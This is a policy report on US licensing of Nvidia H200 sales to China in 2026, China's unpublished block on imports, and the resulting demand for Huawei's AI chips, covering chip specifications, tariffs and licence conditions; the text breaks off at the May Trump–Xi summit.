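# China's resistance to Nvidia H200 purchases and the demand for Huawei's AI chips in 2026

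## The chips, the companies and the rules before 2026

The American company Nvidia designs the H200 chip for training and running AI models in data centres. US rules in effect barred its sale to China until January 2026, when the US government began to license sales to approved Chinese customers. The Chinese government then kept most of the chips out through unpublished instructions. Over the same months, Chinese technology companies placed large orders with Huawei, the telecoms and electronics company that is also China's leading designer of AI chips. China's restrictions may have led to those orders, but judging whether they did requires some knowledge of the chips and of what both governments had done since 2022.

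### What an AI chip does

An AI model is a large collection of numbers, called weights, and using it means repeatedly multiplying those weights by other numbers. AI chips suit this work because they perform a huge number of calculations at once, as ABC News explains in *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). Training builds a model by using data to adjust its weights, while inference runs the finished model for users.

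Training and inference both need processing power (how many calculations a chip completes per second) and memory bandwidth (how much data moves on and off the chip per second), but in different proportions. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025), training demands a lot of both because huge numbers of chips run together for a long period. For inference, bandwidth often matters more. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, explains why in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025). A chip first processes the user's whole query, a step limited by processing power. It then writes the answer piece by piece. For each piece, it fetches the model's weights from memory again but does little arithmetic on them, so its processors spend much of their time waiting for data.

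The table compares Huawei's Ascend 910C, its best chip at the end of 2025, with three Nvidia chips: the H20, a weakened chip for the Chinese market; the H200; and the B200, from the newer Blackwell generation that US rules keep out of China. The H200 and B200 figures come from *NVIDIA H200 SXM* and *NVIDIA B200*, specification pages by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis. The 910C figures come from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*, and the H20's memory figures come from Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*. The table's figure for the H20's computing power is half the 8-bit speed that the Institute for Progress gives.

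| Chip | Computing power (trillion 16-bit operations per second) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB per second) | Operations per byte fetched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 96 | 4.0 | 37 |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 141 | 4.8 | 206 |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 2,250 | 180 | 8.0 | 281 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 780 | 128 | 3.2 | 244 |

Nvidia lists 1,979 trillion operations per second for the H200, twice the figure in the table, because it assumes that half the numbers in a calculation are zeros, which the chip can skip. The table's figures exclude this shortcut for every chip.

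The last column divides computing power by bandwidth. *SGEMM-cube* (2025), a technical paper on an older Huawei chip, uses this ratio to measure how demanding a chip is to program. It is the number of operations a program must perform on each byte it fetches to keep the processors busy. The H20's ratio is only 37, so it is easy to keep busy on inference. It has less than a fifth of the 910C's computing power but a quarter more bandwidth, which gave Chinese companies a reason to prefer it if they mainly wanted to serve a finished model, but little reason if they wanted to train one.

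The H200 beats the 910C in computing power, memory and bandwidth. On paper its lead in computing power is modest, about 27 percent from these figures and about 32 percent according to the Institute for Progress. The lead seems to be larger in use. Nvidia's H100, an earlier chip, has the same processing power as the H200 but less bandwidth. DeepSeek researchers concluded that the 910C performs 60 percent as well as the H100, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The 910C's specifications imply nearly 80 percent.

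By late 2025, the H200 was no longer Nvidia's best chip, as it belongs to the Hopper generation, which came before Blackwell. But 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented AI clusters still ran mainly on Hopper chips that December, and the Institute for Progress estimated that a Chinese laboratory could use H200s to match an American training cluster for about 50 percent more money.

### Why software ties a buyer to a supplier

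Part of the gap between the 910C's specifications and its performance comes from software. Programs run on Nvidia's chips through a software layer called CUDA and on Huawei's through one called CANN. Most AI developers learned on CUDA, and years of code have been written for it.

Moving that code is laborious because the chips are designed differently. On the Ascend 910A, the older chip that *SGEMM-cube* examines, the program has to specify every transfer of data between the chip's layers of memory, with no automatic cache to make up for poor planning. *AMLA* (2025), a paper on speeding up a common AI calculation on newer Ascend chips, describes separate cores for multiplying large blocks of numbers and for simpler step-by-step operations. These cores do not share working memory, so results have to travel between them through the chip's main memory, which slows a carelessly written program.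 Engineers who bring a model over from Nvidia therefore have to rewrite and retune its most heavily used routines.

Huawei's software is also prone to malfunction and hard to fix, especially in large clusters, according to the Institute for Progress, which gives this as the reason Chinese companies train their models overwhelmingly on American chips. It also reports that the Chinese government made DeepSeek work with Huawei, and that DeepSeek failed to complete a training run as a result, although it owned Nvidia chips. A company that has already paid to move its code to Huawei's chips has less reason to go back to Nvidia, so a period without Nvidia chips could affect orders long after it ended.

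### The buyers and the officials

The largest Chinese buyers are ByteDance, which owns TikTok; Alibaba, an online retailer with a large cloud business; and Tencent, which runs the messaging service WeChat. All three develop their own AI models and rent out computing power. DeepSeek is a much smaller company that does little except build models. It trained a well-known one on the H800, an earlier Nvidia chip for China.

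These companies were short of chips before 2026. DeepSeek has repeatedly named computing power as its biggest constraint, most recently in a technical paper in December 2025. American cloud companies were then investing seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors, and the Council on Foreign Relations attributes the difference mainly to the chips that Chinese companies could not get. The Council argues for strict export controls, but its explanation is consistent with DeepSeek's complaint.

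Chinese officials partly decide which chips the companies may buy. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees the technology and telecoms industries. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, has a say over large investment projects, including data centres. The General Administration of Customs controls what crosses the border. A US export licence does not bind these agencies, so a Chinese company may be unable to import chips even when Washington has approved the order.

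### US controls and the H20

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security licenses exports. In October 2022 it restricted sales to China of chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, a 2020 model. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the aim was to stop China from assembling enough computing power to develop and run AI models at scale.

The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a report for members of the US Congress, describes how Nvidia redesigned its chips to comply with US export rules. Nvidia first offered the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 with slower connections between chips. A single H800 could still calculate about as fast as an H100. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security closed that gap by setting limits on total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's operations per second, in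 trillions, by the number of bits in each number it handles. The H200 scores about 15,800 (989 times 16). Nvidia then offered the H20, which scores about 2,400. The H20 had lost most of its processing power but kept its fast memory, so it was good at inference and still allowed under a rule based on processing power.

In 2020 the first Trump administration extended US controls to any manufacturer that used American technology to make chips for Huawei. That cut the company off from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that makes Nvidia's chips, and left it dependent on SMIC, a Chinese contract manufacturer that cannot buy the most advanced equipment. In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips would violate US export controls.

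The H20 remained on sale in China until April 2025, when the second Trump administration told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the chip there. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that officials had privately told the leading chip companies about a new limit on any chip with memory bandwidth above 1.1 terabytes per second, whatever its processing power. The H20's bandwidth is 4.0 terabytes per second. In July the administration said it would grant licences after all, and in August it approved sales on condition that the US government receive 15 percent of the proceeds.

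By then Chinese officials had begun to object. At the end of July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over what it described as security risks in the H20, and in August officials urged Chinese companies to avoid the chip. According to Reuters, a de facto Chinese block on the H20 began around that month. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, later said the company's share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen to zero.

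The pressure spread beyond the H20 in September, when the internet regulator effectively blacklisted the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had designed for China. The same month, China's market regulator said Nvidia had broken the terms of a 2020 merger approval. The Congressional Research Service says those terms required Nvidia to let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of its chips, which US export controls made difficult. According to Counterpoint Research's *NVIDIA GPUs Fit into China AI Chip Self sufficiency Plan*, officials reportedly barred ByteDance from using more Nvidia chips in new data centres, and state procurement lists now favoured Huawei and Cambricon, a smaller Chinese chip designer.

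Analysts disagreed about why China refused the H20. The Council on Foreign Relations thought the refusal was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic", because China was too short of chips to really want to turn any away. The Institute for Progress noted that Chinese regulators were ostensibly promoting domestic alternatives. Both explanations could be true, and the H20 episode can't show how much each mattered, because China could refuse that chip without losing much. A stronger chip would be a better test. Officials who had been holding out for one should have accepted it, while officials who were mainly reserving a market for Huawei would have had more reason to keep it out, since it was a greater threat to Huawei's sales.

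### The decision to allow the H200

President Trump met Chinese President Xi Jinping in South Korea in October 2025. Trump said afterwards that they had discussed Chinese purchases of American chips, though not the most advanced Blackwell models. In November his administration declined to allow exports of the B30A, a less powerful Blackwell chip that Nvidia had proposed for China. On 8 December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent going to the US government.

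Before the United States permitted H200 sales to China, the Bureau of Industry and Security reviewed applications for them under a presumption of denial, which some lawyers regard as "effectively barring" exports, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). The H200 had more than six times the H20's computing power.

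Huawei's progress was one reported reason for allowing H200 exports to China. According to Tom's Hardware, White House officials had looked at the performance of Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a system of 384 Ascend 910C chips. SemiAnalysis calculated that it delivers almost twice the computing power of Nvidia's comparable system of 72 Blackwell chips, although each Ascend has only about a third of a Blackwell's performance. It also uses about four times the electricity. The administration apparently hoped that access to the H200 would keep Chinese developers on CUDA. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, argued that exports would discourage Chinese competitors from redoubling their efforts to catch up. Nvidia also had a commercial interest, and the Council on Foreign Relations noted that Huang was among the technology executives who reportedly pressed the White House on the restrictions.

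The Institute for Progress rejected the assumption, central to the argument for the sales, that an H200 sold in China replaces a Huawei chip. It argued that Huawei could not make enough chips to meet Chinese demand, so American chips would add to China's computing power and leave Huawei's sales largely unchanged. The institute also expected the Chinese government to sustain demand for domestic chips through procurement mandates whatever the United States did. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could otherwise produce in a year until 2028 or 2029. That result depends heavily on the sales figure, which was an assumption rather than a forecast.

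The dispute also matters for Huawei's orders. If Huawei could already sell every chip it made, keeping the H200 out would add to its waiting customers but not to the number of chips it delivered in the short run. The policy would have a larger effect on sales if Huawei had spare chips, or if buyers would otherwise have delayed moving to CANN. The Ascend 950PR, which accounts for most of Huawei's 2026 orders, was not yet on the market when Trump made his announcement. Nvidia could not ship H200s yet either, because the Commerce Department did not issue the necessary licensing rule until mid-January.

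## The terms on which the United States licensed H200 sales

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January 2026. Officials had presumed that they would refuse applications to sell the H200 to China. Under the new rule, they review an application case by case if the exporter certifies that the sale meets a list of conditions, or promises to supply that certification before export. Otherwise, the presumption of denial still applies. The bureau expected the change to lead to about 100 more licence applications a year.

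A chip qualifies if its total processing performance is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is well within both limits, while the Blackwell B200 exceeds both, with a processing score of 36,000. AMD's MI325X also qualifies.

Case-by-case review applies only to exports from the United States to customers located in China or Macau. If a Chinese company wants H200s for a data centre in another country, officials still apply a presumption of denial.

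### The volume cap

Exports of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed 50 percent of its US sales, measured by total processing performance. For the H200, the US figure covers every chip that US customers have received for use in the United States, from the commercial launch to the date of the licence application. The bureau's introduction to the rule counts chips shipped instead, but the limit is the same because every H200 has the same processing performance. If US customers had received one million H200s, Nvidia could export 500,000.

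The cap on each chip therefore depends on American sales of that chip, not on Nvidia's production or worldwide sales. Sales of Blackwell chips do not raise the H200 cap, so it would grow slowly once American customers had moved on from the H200. The rule would also rule out exports of another chip like the H20, because a chip with no American sales would have a cap of zero.

The exporter must also show that the sales will not delay any American order for its advanced chips, including chips newer than the H200, or use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users. If Blackwell chips were scarce, these conditions could restrict H200 exports well before Nvidia reached the 50 percent cap. The conditions depend largely on what Nvidia reports about its orders and production, although the bureau intends to check such certifications routinely.

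### Testing

Before any shipment leaves the United States, an independent laboratory must confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter stated in its application. The laboratory measures processing performance, memory bandwidth, the speed of the chip's connections to other chips, and the amount of memory in its package. It can test a representative sample of each batch that it chooses itself.

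The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there, and have no financial stake in the exporter, the customer or anyone else involved in the sale. The bureau can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason. The exporter then loses access to case-by-case review until it finds another laboratory.

When it announced the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security said the tests would verify the chips' "performance and security", but the rule itself lists only performance measurements. Such tests would do little to answer the Chinese internet regulator's earlier security complaints about the H20.

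### Checks on customers and end uses

The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military or military-intelligence use, or for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons. No party to the sale may be on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations it regards as a security concern. Listed organisations may not use the chips remotely either.

Remote use gets so much attention because the largest Chinese buyers rent out computing power. A company such as Alibaba could pass every check and then rent its H200s to a customer that would have failed. The Chinese buyer therefore has to describe how it screens customers and physically protects the chips. It must also name any intended cloud customers that are based in China, Russia, Iran or five other listed places, or that have a parent company there. The exporter passes this information to the US government.

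A buyer that rents out H200s also may not transfer the weights of AI models trained on the chips to any user not disclosed in the licence application, unless the bureau authorises it. Read literally, this would prevent the buyer from publishing the weights for anyone to download, as many Chinese AI companies do. The condition would be hard to enforce, because it is not possible to tell from a model's weights which chips it was trained on.

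### Why the chips pass through the United States

The January rule eases licensing only for chips exported from the United States. Shipments to China from other countries still face a presumption of denial, according to the law firm Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). The chips must also be tested in the United States. Because TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, Nvidia has to import the chips into the United States, have a laboratory test them, and then export them to China.

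The US government collects its 25 percent through a tariff when the chips enter the United States. Trump imposed the tariff on 14 January in Proclamation 11002, which applies to "a very narrow category of semiconductors", as quoted by the law firm Thompson Hine. Its legal basis is Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president adjust duties on imports that threaten national security. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the tariff and the export rule share the same performance thresholds.

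The tariff applies to chips that are not intended for use in the United States, as the law firm White & Case explains in *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*. It therefore covers H200s that enter the country on their way to China. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Additional Tariff Imposed on Imports of Some Semiconductors* lists chips for American data centres among the exemptions.

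The proclamation does not allow drawback, the refund of duty that importers can often claim when they re-export goods, according to EY's *US Section 232 proclamation imposes 25% tariff on certain semiconductors* (2026). Drawback would have refunded the duty on chips sold to China, since all of them leave the US again. Importers can also avoid some duties by keeping goods in a foreign trade zone, an area outside US customs territory for duty purposes, and exporting them from there. The January rule appears to prevent this by requiring testing within US customs territory.

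JD Supra describes the payment Trump announced in December as a fee for allowing the sales. Collecting it as an import tariff avoids the US Constitution's ban on export taxes.

### What 25 percent comes to

The tariff is a percentage of the value that the importer declares to customs. If Nvidia sells an H200 to a Chinese customer for $27,000 and the importer declares the full price, the tariff is $6,750. Nvidia could pay it out of its own revenue and keep $20,250, or add it to the bill and charge the customer $33,750.

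The declared value could be lower, however, because US customs law normally starts from the price paid in the sale that brings the goods into the country, which may not be the price the Chinese customer pays. If Nvidia bought the chip from its manufacturer and imported it at a declared value of $10,000, for example, the tariff would be $2,500, or about 9 percent of the final price. The tariff would be $6,750 if the full price were declared, but the rate alone does not guarantee the government a quarter of each sale.

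Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). A 25% tariff on the full price of those products would have raised $600 million.

### The licences

By May 2026 the United States had approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies. They included Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to Reuters reporting cited by AsiaOne. The Commerce Department keeps individual licence applications confidential, so public information about the buyers comes mainly from the press.

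The licensed quantities are harder to establish, but later reports suggest a minimum. In November, Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, waiting to enter mainland China. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so if Nvidia exported all those chips under the January rule, its licences must have covered at least that many. That would average 60,000 for each of the ten companies, if no others were involved. Under the 50 percent cap, American customers would have to have received at least 1.2 million H200s.

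Licences may have reached more buyers by mid-July, when Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, reported a broader group of customers but still negligible deliveries. By then the main obstacle was in China, where customs officers had been blocking the chips.

It is unclear how closely American officials examined each application. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Applying the conditions requires considerable judgement, particularly about supply and the buyers' own customers, so a hurried review could make them much weaker in practice than as written.

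### The administration's reasons and the objections in Congress

Trump said the policy would "support American jobs, strengthen U.S. Manufacturing, and benefit American taxpayers", as quoted in ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The tariff provides money for taxpayers, but the benefit to American manufacturing is less direct because the chips come from Taiwan.

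Kessler argued that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Like David Sacks's case for the exports, this argument depends on the disputed claim that H200 sales would slow Huawei. In the rule itself, the Bureau of Industry and Security gave a more defensive reason for the conditions, which was to ensure that China's advanced computing capabilities did not exceed those of the United States. The 50 percent cap only partly serves that aim, because it limits American chips but not those China makes itself.

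Members of both parties in Congress wanted tighter limits. In December 2025, Republican senator Pete Ricketts and Democratic senator Chris Coons introduced the SAFE CHIPS Act, which would have barred the Commerce Department for 30 months from licensing sales of chips more powerful than those China could already buy. In January 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress review and block sales of advanced AI chips much as it can block arms sales. Supporters of these bills feared that the chips would strengthen China's armed forces and its AI companies, a risk that the case-by-case policy leaves the administration to judge.

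### The rules of 16 November 2026

On 16 November the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security released another rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect three days later. It mainly concerns American chips that Chinese companies use over the internet.

The bureau had taken the position since 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese company could therefore rent advanced Nvidia chips in a foreign data centre even if it could not have bought them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the new rule as a way to bring remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments. ("Super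 intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI.)

Exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced AI chips will go into a data centre that supplies a large amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, equivalent to about 760 H200s or 333 B200s. Connected data centres that work as a single system count together, even if they are on different sites, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centres that already supply more than the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.

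The United States requires a license for H200 sales to China rather than banning them outright, and officials will consider applications case by case. The requirement exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show a user. The exemption matters to ByteDance and Alibaba, which run such systems at very large scale, but it does not cover training general AI models.

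The rule contains three other main changes:

- Exporters need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that chips will be diverted. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements.
- Chip designers in certain countries have fewer ways to show a manufacturer that their advanced chips fall outside US controls.
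- The bureau formally withdrew most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from the last days of the Biden administration that the Trump administration had never enforced.

These changes leave in place the policy of reviewing H200 sales to China case by case. The data-centre control may overlap with this policy, because it applies to data centres "wherever located", and a Chinese cloud company that rents out licensed H200s in China could supply more than 12 million units to Chinese customers. But H200 sales to such a company already needed a licence, and the January conditions already covered its cloud customers, so the practical effect on licensed sales looks small. Nvidia said on 17 November that it had stopped shipping H200s to China, but it gave no reason.

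John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed the rule. In the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), he said that America's most advanced AI chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". His statement is compatible with selling the H200 if "most advanced" means Blackwell.

The November rule came too late to explain the orders that Huawei had reportedly received by May. Chinese companies could still rent Nvidia chips abroad when they placed those orders, so keeping the H200 out of China did not make Huawei and other domestic suppliers their only source of computing power.

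## How China blocked H200 purchases from January to June 2026

On 10 December 2025, two days after Trump said he would allow China to buy H200s, Chinese officials called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent for a series of emergency meetings to weigh the purchases, according to Liu's *China Weighs Nvidia Chip Purchase in Emergency Meetings With Tech Companies*. The National Development and Reform Commission and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology led the meetings, according to Tom's Hardware's *China holds 'emergency meetings' to discuss Nvidia H200 purchases*. Officials asked each company how many H200s it needed and promised guidance once they had reviewed the answers.

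### Orders for two million chips

By the end of December, Chinese technology companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s for 2026, while Nvidia had 700,000 in stock, according to two unnamed sources in Reuters' *Nvidia sounds out TSMC on new H200 chip order* (2025). At about $27,000 per chip, the orders were worth about $54 billion, more than the $50 billion Huang had estimated for the entire Chinese AI market in 2026.

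Most of the orders came from large internet companies, which thought the price was good. A module of eight H200s cost about 1.5 million yuan, 25 percent more than eight H20s had cost, for roughly six times the performance. The nearest grey-market alternative cost over 1.75 million yuan.

The figure of 2 million may still overstate what the companies would have bought. Nvidia said it did not take payment for undelivered orders. If that was true, customers risked little by asking for more chips than they expected to receive, although some Chinese server makers had reportedly placed orders they could not get refunded. Bloomberg reported in January that Alibaba and ByteDance were each ready to order more than 200,000 H200s, which would still mean about $11 billion in sales to just two customers. ByteDance planned to spend about 100 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2026 if China allowed H200 sales,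 enough for about 530,000 H200s at the module price if it bought nothing else.

### The pause, the instruction and the customs order

The first restriction became public on 7 January 2026, when a report by The Information began to circulate. According to the report, officials had asked some technology companies to pause H200 orders. The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026) attributes the details to unnamed insiders, who said officials were still working out import conditions and did not want companies to stockpile chips in the meantime.

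At that point, the pause seemed likely to lead to approval. On 8 January, Bloomberg reported that China expected to allow H200 imports for commercial use as soon as that quarter. The armed forces, government agencies, state-owned enterprises and operators of critical infrastructure would still not be able to buy them. Two days earlier, Huang had said he expected purchase orders, rather than a public announcement from the Chinese government, to signal approval, in remarks carried by LexisNexis' *Nvidia CEO says purchase orders and not formal declaration will signal Chinese*.

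Officials took a harder line on 13 January, when they summoned technology companies and told them not to buy H200s unless necessary, according to three sources cited by Reuters. The Information reported the same day that officials would approve purchases only in special circumstances, such as for university research.

Reuters also reported on 14 January that customs authorities had told customs agents that week that the H200 was not permitted to enter China. It cited three people, two of whom were also sources for the meetings. One said the officials' wording was so severe that "it is basically a ban for now", though this could change. On 15 January, MLex's *China tightens tech supply chains with Nvidia H200 curbs, software ban* (2026) described a customs notice telling server makers and technology companies to halt imports of Nvidia's advanced AI chips. MLex, a regulatory news service, did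 not identify its sources, so it is hard to tell how independent its account was. The US rule that opened the way to H200 licences also took effect on 15 January.

No Chinese official confirmed any of this in public. The customs administration, the industry ministry and the planning agency did not respond to Reuters before publication. On 15 January a journalist asked the Foreign Ministry about Trump's decision to allow the sales and take a 25 percent cut. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, replied only that China had "made clear its position more than once", according to the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on January 15, 2026* (2026).

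### How an unpublished instruction can work as a ban

Chinese regulators often use "window guidance", telling companies informally what to do without issuing a rule. Tom's Hardware notes that officials used the same method in 2025 to steer companies away from Nvidia's chips and towards suppliers such as Huawei.

Such guidance can be effective even without a stated penalty. The planning agency that helped run the December meetings also has a say over large data-centre projects, so a company that ignored its advice on chips could expect trouble with its next data centre. A company willing to defy officials could still pay Nvidia, but the customs order would stop the chips at the border.

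China used similar means against another Nvidia product in May. It stopped granting import permits for the RTX 5090D V2, a gaming card that Chinese AI companies had been using in place of data-centre chips, the Financial Times reported. When The Next Web covered the decision in *China blocks NVIDIA's RTX 5090D V2 imports*, customs had published no notice and given no reason.

Officials can relax an unpublished instruction for one company, or for all of them, without having to repeal anything. The Decoder thought they had probably left the word "necessary" undefined for this reason. A written ban on the H200 would probably also have been easier for the United States to challenge at the World Trade Organization, where China lost a case in 2012 over its exclusion of foreign payment-card companies.

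For the companies, the instruction left basic matters open:

- **Duration.** Officials did not indicate whether they were imposing a formal ban or a temporary measure.
- **Existing orders.** Reuters could not establish whether the directives covered the H200s that companies had already ordered or only new orders.
- **Exemptions.** One source said officials were discussing exceptions for universities and for research and development, but nobody described how a buyer would qualify.

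This uncertainty could push companies towards Huawei even if officials later relented. A company planning a data centre needs to know when its chips will arrive, and nobody could tell it when H200s would. MERICS, a German think tank on China, judged in its comment *In taking H200 chips, Beijing balances self-reliance goals with AI growth* that the uncertainty was benefiting Chinese chipmakers.

### The proposal to tie H200 purchases to Chinese chips

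While restricting H200 purchases, officials also considered tying them to purchases of Chinese chips to support the domestic industry. In December, Tom's Hardware described a cap on how much Nvidia hardware a company could buy, based on its existing and planned purchases of Chinese chips. Reuters described a requirement to buy a certain ratio of Chinese chips with each H200 purchase, but neither outlet gave the ratio.

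There is no good evidence that China adopted either version between January and June. On 8 January, Nusca (2026) wrote in *China reportedly tells tech firms to pause Nvidia H200 orders* that the pause foreshadowed a mandate to buy domestic chips, but no report of a mandate followed. At the end of January, Reuters still described the ratio as something the authorities had discussed. Wang and Delach, student analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, later reviewed the Chinese debate in *Acceleration or Autonomy* and wrote that China was still exploring a quota. Officials could have put a ratio into the unpublished conditions they were then drafting for individual companies, but none of the sources who described those conditions said so.

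A purchase ratio and a block would affect orders for Huawei's chips differently. Under a one-to-one ratio, a company that wanted 100,000 H200s would also have to buy 100,000 Chinese chips, so Nvidia's and Huawei's sales would rise together. Under a block, the company gets no H200s and may order from Huawei instead.

The proposal could have affected orders without taking effect. The December version counted planned purchases of Chinese chips, so a company that expected it to become policy had an incentive to order from Huawei early to raise its future H200 allowance. No source reports that a company did this.

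### Conditional approvals in late January

Two weeks after the customs order, officials appeared to change course. On 28 January, Reuters' *China gives nod to ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy Nvidia's H200* cited four sources who said China had approved purchases of more than 400,000 H200s by the three companies. Other companies were waiting for later rounds of approval. One source said the approvals came during Huang's visit to China.

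The approvals had conditions, which officials were still deciding. A fifth source said the terms were too restrictive and that customers were not yet using the approvals to place orders.

Two people told Reuters that DeepSeek had received a similar approval (*China conditionally approves DeepSeek to buy Nvidia's H200 chips*). The industry and commerce ministries had approved all four companies, and one of the two people said that the National Development and Reform Commission was setting the conditions. Huang told reporters on 29 January that Nvidia had not heard of any approvals and that he believed China was still finalising the licence. When a journalist asked the Foreign Ministry that day to confirm the approvals, spokesperson Guo Jiakun referred specific questions to the "competent authorities" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular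 Press Conference on January 29, 2026*, 2026).

The choice of companies suggests that officials would make exceptions for the developers that most needed computing power. MERICS observed that smaller companies, with less urgent needs, were meanwhile being drawn towards domestic chips. But companies could not import chips while the conditions of their approvals were unfinished, and there is no report that customs withdrew its order at this stage.

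### Delays on the American side

US licence conditions were also an obstacle in these weeks. The US government had been ready to license a sale to ByteDance since about the third week of January, but Nvidia had not accepted some conditions, according to Reuters reporting summarised in Bloomberg's *Nvidia Chip Sale to ByteDance Subject to US Govt Conditions* (2026). One was a "know your customer" requirement, meant to keep the chips from China's military. On 10 February the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told a congressional hearing that Nvidia "must live with" the terms, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia must live with guardrails around its AI chip sales to China* (2026).

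Later that month Nvidia disclosed that it had received a US licence in February for "small amounts of H200 products to specific China-based customers". On 24 February David Peters, the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement, told a House committee that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).

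Nvidia could legally send China few or no H200s in January and February, so the absence of deliveries in those months is weak evidence of how strictly China was enforcing its block. The stalled deliveries of the spring are better evidence, because Nvidia had more American licences by then.

### Conflicting accounts in March and April

In March Nvidia appeared to have overcome both obstacles. Huang told reporters on 17 March that Nvidia had licences for "many customers in China", had received purchase orders, and was restarting H200 production, according to Axios' *Nvidia restarting production for H200 chips for sales in China* (2026). He told CNBC that it had clearance from both governments.

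There was little evidence that China had cleared the purchases. *China Grants Approval to Purchase Nvidia H200 GPUs* (Freifeld, 2026) cited one source who said China had granted licences for many customers. A source at a Chinese company said Nvidia had told the company it could now place orders, but did not know whether the government had given final approval. The Chinese embassy in Washington said it was "not aware of the specifics".

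Lutnick contradicted Huang five weeks later, telling a Senate hearing on 22 April that no H200s had been sold to China because the Chinese government had not let companies buy them. The government was "trying to keep their investment focused on their own domestic industry", he said, according to Reuters' *Nvidia has not yet sold its H200 AI chips to China*. He also said he understood that Chinese cloud companies wanted the chips, according to the Washington Examiner's *Lutnick says US isn't sending China 'best chips' despite Chinese demand*.

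Senator Chris Coons, who had asked Lutnick the question, wrote to him on 5 May about the discrepancy. He asked how many H200s the department had licensed and how many had reached China (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senator Coons investigates Commerce Secretary Lutnick's statements on Nvidia H200 chip exports*, 2026).

At least two explanations could reconcile the accounts. Chinese companies may have had permission to place orders but not to import the chips, in which case Huang treated a partial approval as a complete one. Or Chinese officials may have approved purchases in March and then changed their minds. Reuters lent some support to the second explanation on 14 May, citing one source who said Chinese companies had pulled back after guidance from the government. The source said changes on the US side had partly caused the shift, but it was unclear what had changed.

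According to the same Reuters report, each of the roughly ten Chinese companies with US approval could buy up to 75,000 H200s, but Nvidia had not delivered any. Ten companies could have bought 750,000 chips, worth about $20 billion. That is little more than a third of the 2 million that Chinese companies had reportedly ordered, so the US licences would have left most of the orders unfilled even if China had admitted every chip. The US limits were also tighter than China's January approvals, which allowed ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy more than 400,000 chips. Under the US terms, the three could have bought only 225,000.

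### The Trump–Xi summit in May

Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May looked like a chance to settle the matter. Huang was not on the White House's original list of business leaders, but he boarded Air Force One when it stopped in Alaska.

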